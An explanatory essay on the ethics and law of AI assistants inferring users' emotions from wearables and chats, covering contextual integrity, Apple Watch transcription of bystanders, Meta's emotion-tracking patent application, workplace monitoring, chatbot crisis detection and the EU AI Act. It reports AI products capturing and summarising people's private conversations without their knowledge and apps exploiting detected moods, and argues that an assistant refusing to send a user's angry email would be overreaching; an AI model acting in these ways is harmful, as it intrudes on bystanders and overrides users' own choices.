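The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Privacy in Context* (2009), argues that information should follow the norms of the setting it came from, a standard called contextual integrity. A description of an information flow must specify the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient can properly share a pulse reading of 96 with a cardiologist in confidence. If the cardiologist passes it to the patient's manager, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the patient has grounds for complaint even though they shared the reading willingly.

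Everyday norms are often this specific. Glenn Fleishman describes a gym that bans live streaming in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026). Members may record their own routines for themselves or a coach, but signs ask them to keep other people out of the camera's view. A rule that classified exercise only as "public" or "private" couldn't distinguish between these uses.

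Technology can also change the norms themselves. Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, reports that some people in the San Francisco Bay Area now assume that someone is recording them. If privacy meant only what people expect, a company could make an intrusion acceptable by getting everyone used to it. Nissenbaum addresses this by comparing the new practice with the old one, asking whose interests it serves and whether it supports the purpose of the setting. Patients who think a clinic is analysing their voices may tell the doctor less, which would be a reason to object even if the practice became common.

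If users have a right to mental privacy, inferring their mental states can itself violate it. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed mental privacy as a human right in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), to protect people from unauthorised access to information in their brains. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, includes it in a broader right to "cognitive liberty" in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). In *Privacy 6.0* (2026), Shiner and O'Callaghan say that the emerging idea of privacy as mental integrity is likely to influence the law, alongside older ideas such as control, anonymity and the right to be let alone.

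These writers were mostly concerned with brain recordings, and a pulse gives far less access to a mind than they feared. But mental privacy covers a case that contextual integrity handles less easily. Suppose the assistant infers from the email writer's pulse that they are afraid of their manager, tells nobody and deletes the inference. Under Nissenbaum's account, this could be wrong if the email writer had shared their pulse only for fitness. If they had agreed to general "personalisation", it is harder to say which norm the assistant broke. Someone who values mental privacy can object that the email writer never gave permission for anyone to work out what they were afraid of.

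People infer each other's feelings all day without permission, but Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, gives a reason to treat machines differently. The paper defines emotional privacy as the ability to manage how easily others can read one's emotions, and argues that people need it to present themselves, form relationships and cooperate. A colleague who shakes a clammy hand gets only a brief sign of how someone feels. A machine that can continuously read signals people can't control would take away most of this ability, so consent to one reading doesn't amount to consent to all of them.

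### Does a wrong guess invade privacy?

An AI assistant whose guesses about feelings were no better than chance would have no access to anyone's mind, just as a stranger who says you are sad because of your star sign hasn't learned how you feel. On a strict reading of mental privacy, then, much of today's emotion detection would be too inaccurate to count as an invasion.

That conclusion is too favorable to sensor makers, because the reading behind a wrong guess is usually accurate. The email writer's heart did beat 96 times a minute, whatever the cause. A wrong guess can also force people to reveal private facts. An employee whom software wrongly labels "disengaged" may have to tell a manager about a bereavement or a new medication to correct the record.

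A baseless guess therefore harms someone by misrepresenting them, as a false rumour does, whereas collecting the signal and making them explain themselves intrude on their privacy. Better sensors would reduce the misrepresentation and increase the intrusion. Prégent's *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026) argues that greater accuracy doesn't by itself justify reading people's emotions. A company that responds to privacy complaints by promising a more accurate model hasn't addressed them.

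### People within range of the microphone

A wrist pulse sensor measures only its wearer, but a microphone also picks up other people nearby. This is already a practical problem with Apple's newest watches. Siri Recap listens for as much of the day as the wearer chooses and writes summaries of conversations. Live Rewind shows a transcript of the last 15 seconds when the wearer double-presses a button. Both were in beta in early December 2026, and Apple doesn't offer them to people under 18 or, at first, in the European Union.

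Cox wore one of the watches over the Thanksgiving weekend and then to a café. The watch summarised Cox's chat with a barista, who didn't know it was listening, and then the barista's conversations with other customers, including the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. At home it summarised Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. These results come from one reporter's test of unfinished software, but they conflict with Apple's claim that the feature prioritises conversations the wearer is taking part in.

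Siri Recap doesn't detect emotions. Apple says that the iPhone removes cues to a conversation's tone before sending a condensed text to Apple's servers for summarising. The devices delete the audio after processing it, and the summaries don't label who said what. These measures are serious protections against Apple and thieves, but they do little for the partner, who was presumably concerned that a summary of the therapy session had appeared on someone else's watch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), the partner also said that the summary was inaccurate, which fits the view that an inaccurate account of someone's feelings can still intrude on them.

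Live Rewind plays a chime to alert people nearby. Apple describes no such signal for Siri Recap, which notifies only the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops. Apple asks wearers to "consider those around you". In *Apple is listening*, Hudson (2026) imagines a doctor or specialist nurse in Britain's National Health Service who wears the watch in clinic because the summaries are useful. Patients there have agreed to talk to a clinician, and the clinician can't change the terms of that agreement alone.

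Protecting the wearer's privacy can weaken other people's. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a test by The Verge's Victoria Song, who found that Siri has trouble detecting when its wearer is in a conversation because Apple doesn't train the feature on the wearer's voice. The watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of Song's life. A watch that learned its wearer's voice could discard other voices, but the wearer would have to accept a stored voiceprint.

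For a sensing assistant, that trade looks worthwhile because it needs only its own user's voice to judge how that user feels. A maker could discard all audio except the wearer's speech before inferring anything. Cameras will need similar limits. Emotional AI Lab's *What is emotional AI?* notes that some can estimate heart rate remotely, so they may reveal the pulse of people who never chose to wear a sensor.

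### Emotion monitoring at work

Of all the possible recipients of the data, employers can most easily penalize people for refusing to share it. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) describes a Microsoft patent filing for recording expressions and body language in meetings and an Amazon filing for tracking emotions through the voice. It also describes a prototype, part of the office company WeWork's plans to track productivity, that gave a high happiness score to anyone who managed an uncomfortable smile.

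The 15 US workers interviewed for *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) saw emotion monitoring as a deep violation of their privacy. The interviews also suggested that monitoring could enforce emotional labour, the work of displaying the feelings a job requires, and that workers might fake those feelings to keep their real ones private. A fake smile would not be enough to hide their feelings if the employer measured sweat or heart rate.

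A larger survey, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023) by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, found similar concerns in written answers from 395 US adults. Of these, 32% had experienced or expected no benefit to themselves. Just over half raised privacy concerns, 36% worried that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value, and 33% feared unfair decisions about their jobs. Some respondents saw possible benefits, such as an employer noticing that someone needed support.

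Many of these answers are about systems the respondents had only imagined, and neither study can show how monitoring affects people's health or careers. The workers' reasoning is still convincing. An employer controls pay and promotion, so an employee may agree to wear a stress sensor mainly to stay on good terms with the boss. A wellbeing programme could avoid some of this pressure by giving the readings only to the worker, but a manager can still notice who has declined to join.

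### Where else the data can go

Contractors may hear or see recordings that users thought only a machine would process. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* traces a lawsuit over Apple's Siri to a subcontractor who reported in 2019 that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio. A more recent complaint about Meta's smart glasses, quoted in Fortune (2026), alleges that people reviewing footage to improve Meta's AI saw wearers undressing and using the bathroom. Meta says captured media stays private unless users share it, but contractors may review what users share with Meta AI.

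The clearest cases of misuse involve advertising. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the online therapy service BetterHelp of promising to keep health information private and then passing email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. The same year GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts, agreed to pay $1.5 million over similar sharing, and the FTC also acted against the fertility app Premom. In 2024 the FTC settled for more than $7 million with the mental health company Cerebral, which had sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok.

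The FTC settled these cases without a trial, but a California jury did hear evidence about Flo, a period-tracking app, and found in August 2025 that Meta had unlawfully collected users' data through it. None of these companies needed a sensor that could detect sadness, because signing up for therapy was revealing enough. Turning on an assistant's anxiety support would be too.

Chatbot companies are also becoming advertising businesses. Bot Mutiny reports that 404 Media, a technology news site, bought advertisements in ChatGPT and found that advertisers could target people by the topic of a conversation. This isn't evidence that OpenAI sells access to moods or health records, but a topic such as "can't sleep after a breakup" already reveals a good deal about a person's state.

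Insurers could also use the same signals. The US life insurer John Hancock announced in 2018 that it would include a fitness-tracking programme in all its policies, with rewards for healthy habits. Customers can choose not to share their data, but as the rewards grow, that choice increasingly resembles paying extra for privacy. Insurers could also be more interested in records of stress or poor sleep than in step counts.

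Courts can obtain bodily data that people never meant as testimony. After a house in Ohio burned down, police got a warrant for data from the owner's pacemaker, and a cardiologist judged his account of escaping the fire highly improbable. A judge ruled in 2017 that prosecutors could use the data. Inferences about emotion would be much weaker evidence, since a prosecutor could present an ambiguous pulse as guilt or rage. Georgios Bouchagiar of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whose paper PYMNTS summarises, warns that police could use AI to infer people's emotions before they are conscious of them.

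Thieves could also use embarrassing mood records for blackmail, even if many of the inferences were wrong. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, demanded ransoms from individual patients. About 33,000 people had records there. A sensing assistant that stored years of timestamped moods would be a similar target. Nobody can sell, subpoena or steal a record that no longer exists, so processing readings on the user's own device and deleting them quickly would protect against most of the recipients in this section.

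### Meta's application to track emotions all day

A document from Meta, published on 2 July 2026, describes what such a record might contain. The Hacker News (2026) gives the most detailed account. Glasses, a phone, a watch or a smart speaker would record a person's speech, and a model would infer their mood from the words, tone, pace, sighs and laughter. The system would record the time, place and activity with each inference, and could add pupil size, blink rate, screen time and the posts the person viewed. In one example, it reports that the user sighs most often before bed and is happiest with friends. It would also cite the words behind an inference, such as harsh words that led it to infer anger.

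404 Media's headline, *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*, overstates the facts. The document, US 2026/0182881, is a published patent application, not a granted patent. Meta has announced no such product, and eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) reports a Meta spokesperson saying the company may not build it even if it gets the patent.

News reports differ on whether Meta's patent filing mentions advertising. DoNews' *Meta专利曝光AI情绪追踪可穿戴设备*, a Chinese news brief, reports that the filing explicitly mentions using the data to target advertisements. The Hacker News and eWeek describe no such passage, though eWeek reports that Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, fears Meta would use emotional profiles to profit from people's vulnerabilities. The stated use is fitness coaching, but The Hacker News points out that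 the three independent claims, which define the invention most broadly, cover emotional analysis on its own, and that only narrower claims mention workouts.

The worry about advertising is still reasonable when a company earns most of its money from ads, but how the data is stored matters more for consent. Some versions would process speech on the device, while others would log timestamped speech patterns on servers, and a user who agreed to "coaching" might not know which they had. Amazon's Halo wristband, which launched in 2020 and assessed users' tone of voice, processed speech on the phone and then deleted it. A US senator still objected, and Amazon discontinued the product line in 2023 without citing privacy as the reason.

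### What people say they accept

Surveys suggest that people judge the use of emotional and bodily data largely by who receives it and why. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, 61% opposed using artificial intelligence to track workers' movements on the job, and about 70% opposed using it to analyse their facial expressions. Sharing data for research had more support in a 2019 Pew survey, where 41% found it acceptable for makers of fitness trackers to give users' data to scientists studying exercise and heart disease, and 35% found it unacceptable.

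Many people also care whether the data identifies them. Andrew McStay, who directs the Emotional AI Lab, commissioned a survey of 2,068 UK adults in 2015. About half rejected emotion detection in any form, 31% would accept it if the data didn't identify them, and only 8% would accept it if the data did. A sensing assistant would normally use identifying data, the least accepted kind, because it has to link each pulse reading to a particular user.

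These surveys predate chatbots that connect to a watch, and opinions may have softened as people got used to sharing health data with them. Answers also depend on who people imagine will see the data when the question doesn't say. Many of the people who told Hollis and colleagues they wanted automatic stress tracking probably pictured a private display, while the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed pictured a manager seeing the data. A more useful survey would describe one reading, such as the late-night pulse of 96, and ask the same people whether their assistant, doctor, insurer and employer may each see it.

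## Should an assistant act on distress that a user has not mentioned?

An assistant that never inferred anything users hadn't chosen to share would keep the email writer's moods private, but it might also do nothing for someone in serious danger. The strongest moral case for sensing is that a company may be failing that person if it could easily detect the danger and decides not to look. The argument applies to what users type as well as to their heart rate. Chatbot makers already screen conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and emotional dependence on the chatbot, and some laws now require them to have a plan for users in crisis.

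### What chatbots do now

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often such signs appear in ChatGPT. It also reports how often the model responded as OpenAI wanted in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations of each kind, before and after an update to GPT-5. These appear to be the company's latest rates.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Desired responses before the update | Desired responses after |
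|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rates into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users.

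These rates are rough because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, two-thirds of the 0.15% it flagged would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures. The test scores also depend on what counts as a good response, and the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

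Anthropic uses a small model that scans conversations with Claude and displays a banner with helplines when it detects a possible risk. *Crisis helpline support in Claude* states that the linked support services receive no information about the conversation or the account. *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, the figure was 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5.

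OpenAI has had the same trouble with long conversations. In May 2026 it introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A request that seems harmless on its own may look different alongside these notes. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread over several conversations.

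Independent testers have been less impressed. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the institute thought were warranted. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for a history of such conversations would reduce false alarms, but it would fail a teenager who asks for help on the first day. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

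Claude did better in an earlier assessment by the institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media (2026), which found that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. The organisation still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because it couldn't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

Companies built many of these safeguards under pressure from bereaved families. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations* describes a system that flagged multiple messages for self-harm without intervening. OpenAI responded to the publicity with a post about its safeguards and added parental controls the next month. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle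 lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported a settlement in principle. More suits against OpenAI followed. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) covered one in June, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three that it had filed. The claims in these suits are allegations, and a settlement in principle doesn't establish fault.

### What a watch could add to words

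Mania is probably the best candidate for acting on unmentioned distress, because a reduced need for sleep is one of its symptoms and sleep is what watches track best. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger when, for example, a user says they believe they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have made them feel invincible. A watch could record the sleepless nights of someone who didn't mention them, but it would record much the same for the parent of a newborn.

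Some evidence suggests that the body may show suicidal distress that a person denies. Katie Busch and colleagues (2003) studied the records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. Most of those whose last conversation was on record had denied suicidal thoughts, yet most of the 76 had been severely anxious or agitated in their final week. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many equally agitated patients survived. When Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research, known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, so a racing pulse alone is unlikely to predict them better.

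NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 and looking for work when she complained to her parents of anxiety and poor sleep. They reasonably guessed that she was worried about her future. A watch would have recorded the same poor sleep but would not have helped them identify the cause. Meanwhile, she was telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. The chatbot didn't need a sensor to detect her distress, but it was difficult to determine what it should do about it.

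### Is there a duty to notice?

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, because a life matters far more than muddy clothes. Most people accept some duty of easy rescue when the danger is grave and the rescuer would sacrifice little.

In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a pond, whereas a sensing assistant would first have to look for distress. Passers-by have no duty to patrol ponds, but lifeguards do, and so arguably does someone who opens a pond to the public and encourages night swimming. A company that invites people to discuss their troubles with a chatbot is in a similar position. It also can't easily claim that looking is impractical. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while some users were having disturbing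 conversations, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for self-harm or distress.

Looking for distress may be cheap for the company but still intrude on users, since finding the 0.15% means monitoring the other 99.85%. With typed words the extra intrusion is fairly small, because the chatbot already has to process a message to answer it. Monitoring pulses would require the company to collect new data from a billion people, with much weaker evidence that it would help. The duty to notice distress is therefore strong for typed words but weak for bodily signals, unless a user already shares them. If a user has connected their sleep data and asks ChatGPT to explain it, and the record shows four nights with almost no sleep, an answer that ignored those nights would be hard to defend.

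### When is it right to intervene?

An assistant that notices distress must still work out what it may do about it. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good, and soft paternalism permits this only when the choice might not be voluntary. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the example of a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. A bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later extended the idea to stopping someone long enough to find out whether they are acting voluntarily.

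This account fits a suicidal crisis well, because such a crisis can be brief and can distort a person's judgement. It mostly doesn't fit an angry email. The writer may regret sending it, but they know what they are doing, and an assistant that refused to send it would be imposing its own view of office politics. Feinberg's version also supports less intervention than its defenders sometimes want, since an assistant that needs to find out whether someone is in danger can ask them, which is a much smaller step than alerting their family.

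Someone who respects the user's silence would object even to that. People may hide suicidal thoughts because they fear losing a job, custody of a child or their freedom. They may also want one place where they can talk without prompting an intervention. If assistants acted on signs that users hadn't meant to give, some people would take off the watch and others would censor what they type, so the assistant would lose its better source of information. But not everyone chooses to stay silent. Some people are too ashamed to speak and others haven't realised how unwell they are, and an assistant can't use a pulse to distinguish them from someone who has thought about it and wants to be left alone.

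Offering help without ever imposing it avoids most of this difficulty, because an offer is useful to someone who is ashamed to ask, and someone who wants privacy can decline it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature for adults that comes close to this. The user nominates a friend or relative, who has to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time.

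Alerting a contact is far easier to justify if the user agreed to it in advance. This option helps people with nobody to nominate the least, though they may have the greatest need for it.

### "But people read each other's moods all the time"

Nobody thinks a colleague who sees the email writer's clenched jaw and asks what is wrong should have obtained consent first. Defenders of sensing argue that machines may also notice and ask without consent. This is a good argument against the claim that any unrequested inference about a feeling is wrong, but it is less convincing as a defence of actual products, for four reasons.

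- **Scale.** A colleague who mistakes concentration for anger annoys a few people. The same mistake in a popular model recurs in millions of conversations.
- **Memory.** A colleague's impression fades, while software can store it with a date. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own tests, so some of what ChatGPT "remembers" about a user's worst week may be wrong.
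- **Commercial interest.** The colleague earns nothing by keeping the conversation going. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how OpenAI's safety researchers thought of nudging people to take breaks from very long sessions but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. The idea lapsed for months. Some staff doubted the study behind it, so money may not have been the reason, but a friend would have had no product team to persuade.
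- **Mutual visibility.** The writer can see the colleague looking, read the colleague's face in return and change the subject. The colleague also sees only what shows, which doesn't include a heart rate.

Keeping the data on the user's device and deleting it promptly would prevent a lasting record, but every phone would still make the same errors. The company could also still use the data to sell things, because it writes the software, and a phone can time a subscription offer to a racing pulse without sending the pulse data anywhere. Users still wouldn't know what the assistant had inferred unless it told them. An assistant that kept the data local, deleted it promptly, disclosed its inferences and sold nothing would be quite like an observant colleague, except that it would also measure the user's pulse.

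### How sure should it be?

The more harm a false alarm does, the surer an assistant should be before it responds. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in crisis, *B* the benefit of responding if they are, and *C* the harm of responding if they aren't. Responding is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). The values of *C* below are invented, and *B* is always 100.

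| Response | What a false alarm does | Harm (*C*) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gentler tone | The reply sounds a little patronising | 1 | 1% |
| A question | It interrupts the user and may feel intrusive | 4 | 4% |
| A helpline number | It implies that the user seems suicidal, or feels like a brush-off | 10 | 9% |
| Contact with a third party | It exposes something private and possibly untrue, and the user can't take it back | 150 | 60% |

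Other people would choose different numbers, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would give a phone call to someone's mother a lower threshold than a change of tone. Contacting a third party might also do more good than the other responses, but even if it did three times as much, its threshold would fall only to 33%, still far above the others.

On these figures, an alert from the hypothetical crisis detector, which was right 8% of the time, would justify asking a question but not displaying a helpline number. A crisis is far more likely when a user types a statement of suicidal intent, so displaying the number is reasonable then. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists local crisis resources and encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones, and reserves directions to emergency help for the most serious cases. When someone else reports concern about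 a user, Anthropic considers how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

Human review can raise confidence before anyone contacts a third party, but only if there are few enough cases to review. The 8% detector, applied to 800 million people, would wrongly flag about 8 million of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with disturbing messages, and adding alerts from watches would give it far more cases than it could review.

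Calling the police is the most drastic way to involve a third party. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for privacy, but might do so when a user posed an imminent threat to others. That threshold came under scrutiny after a shooter killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, says that some of the employees who reviewed the account wanted to alert the police. Their managers decided against it. OpenAI also defended its caution on the grounds that unannounced police visits can distress young people.

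OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government that a referral no longer depends on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would now report the account in the Tumbler Ridge case. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for the failure to alert the police, the German broadcaster DW reported. But OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A lower threshold will catch more attackers, but it will also send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting. Heart-rate data would not have made the decision in Tumbler Ridge any easier, because the warning signs were in what the user wrote.

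### Asking the user

An assistant that suspects something is wrong can ask the user about it. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking about suicide led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts, though many people worry that the question will plant the idea. People asked the questions in those studies, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots.

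The user's answer is also much better evidence than a pulse reading. Suppose the 8% detector prompts the assistant to ask, and that 60% of people in crisis would say yes, as would 2% of the others, by mistake or as a joke. After a yes, the probability of a crisis rises from 8% to about 72%. After a no, it falls to about 3%, which is too low to justify asking again, given the figures in the table. The assistant could keep its tone gentle and let the user return to the subject later.

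The best argument for sensing is the 40% who say no while in crisis, and the study by Busch and colleagues suggests the real share could be higher. A sensor can give the assistant a reason to ask, but it can't make people answer truthfully or justify overruling them when they don't. Much of the benefit may be available without a sensor if the assistant asks when a user's words are worrying or checks in at times the user has chosen.

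An assistant can also ask well before anything is wrong. When someone connects a watch, the assistant could offer to warn them early about lost sleep, as a person with bipolar disorder might request, and ask whether they would want anyone else to know. Someone who says no to both has chosen to stay silent, and a raised pulse at 11:40 p.m. is no good reason for an assistant to override that choice.

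## What does the law forbid, allow and require?

Since July 2026, Chinese law has required a companion chatbot that detects that a user is clearly at risk of suicide to alert the user's guardian or emergency contact, even if the user would rather keep it private. In the European Union, an employer who used smart rings to infer employees' stress levels would usually be breaking the law, even if every employee had agreed. US law varies by state and often depends on what the maker claims the product does.

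### The European ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has forbidden using AI to infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). Companies may not sell a system for that purpose either. The ban exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but it applies even if the person consents. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the unequal power between employers and staff, as well as doubts about the science.

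The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive reads the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. Medical reasons cover treatment but not general wellbeing, so an employer can't justify a system that monitors stress or looks for burnout by calling it a health measure. Safety reasons cover threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the ban also protects job applicants and people on probation. It doesn't protect customers, so a call centre may use software to detect anger in callers, though not in its employees.

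### Which inferences count

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data about someone's face, voice, pulse or typing rhythm, but not the words they type. An assistant that infers anger from a user's heart rate is therefore probably an emotion recognition system, but one that infers it from the wording of a draft is not.

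Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, a limit it takes from elsewhere in the Act, so the law firm Stevens & Bolton tells clients that inferring emotions from other data is not prohibited. If the Court of Justice disagreed, software that rates employees' moods from their emails would be illegal.

The legal distinction between written words and body signals makes more sense as a rule about what employees can control than as a rule about accuracy. An angry email is much better evidence of anger than a watch's stress score, but employees can't choose their pulse the way they choose their words.

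Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, and neither does a visible expression unless someone infers an emotion from it. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the Commission's example: software that detects a smile isn't recognising emotion, but software that concludes the person is happy is. By the same logic, an assistant can tell the email writer that their heart rate is higher than usual without recognising emotion, but calling them stressed probably counts as recognising it. This is uncertain because the Act's examples of emotions include anger, shame and excitement but not stress. A maker could try to avoid the rules by renaming its stress score "strain" or "readiness", but the Commission's refusal to allow general stress monitoring at work suggests that this wouldn't succeed in workplaces.

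General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because the definition of an emotion recognition system depends on the system's purpose. If a language model infers a user's mood unprompted, its maker can argue that the product doesn't meet the definition. The workplace ban is harder to avoid because it covers use as well as sale. A manager who gives an ordinary chatbot recordings of meetings and asks who sounded resentful would be breaking the ban, whatever the chatbot's maker intended.

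### What European law requires elsewhere

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal in the EU, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is suitably accurate. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, a company can sell Europeans a stress-sensing assistant without meeting the Act's accuracy standard for high-risk systems. Of the delayed duties, accuracy matters most for sensing assistants, because some watches track reported stress poorly.

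The delay comes from a 2026 amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which is known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI" and took effect on 27 July. It kept the ban on inferring emotions and added bans on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways a system can become high-risk, to exclude functions that only offer convenience or assist the user.

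Companies already have to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. National Law Review reports that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and that the Omnibus didn't postpone it. Companies must disclose that the system is operating, but not what it inferred or how that changed a reply. The headset experiment found no sign that this kind of disclosure protects people's opinions.

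Two further bans concern manipulation. The first covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and the second covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Neither requires proof of intent, because a distorting effect is enough, but both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It would therefore be hard to prosecute a companion app that delays a user's goodbye by a minute or two, or an app that makes a subscription offer when the user's heart rate rises. The second ban doesn't list heartbreak as a vulnerability, though an app that deceived a heartbroken user into serious harm could still fall under the first.

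### Health data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills some of these gaps. It gives special protection to data concerning health, and companies usually need a person's explicit consent to use it. Heart rate and sleep records normally qualify once they reveal something about a person's health. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can also qualify when it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, so a chatbot that infers depression from ordinary typing may be handling health data. A passing mood is less clearly covered, because emotion isn't a protected category of its own.

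The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company uses it to identify someone. A system that measures how tense a speaker sounds, without trying to identify them, may therefore fall outside its strictest rules while meeting the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that a system that the AI Act doesn't prohibit can still be unlawful under the GDPR. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then roughly €700,000, for using AI to analyse the emotions of people who phoned customer service. The bank hadn't properly told callers about the analysis or let them object to it. The AI Act's workplace ban wouldn't have protected them, because they were customers.

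These rules may change. A second Digital Omnibus proposes amendments to the GDPR, but as of 1 July it still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The United States: identity, health and nerves

The United States has no equivalent of the European ban. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company that sells a smart ring or a chatbot. State laws cover part of the gap, but they differ in what they protect.

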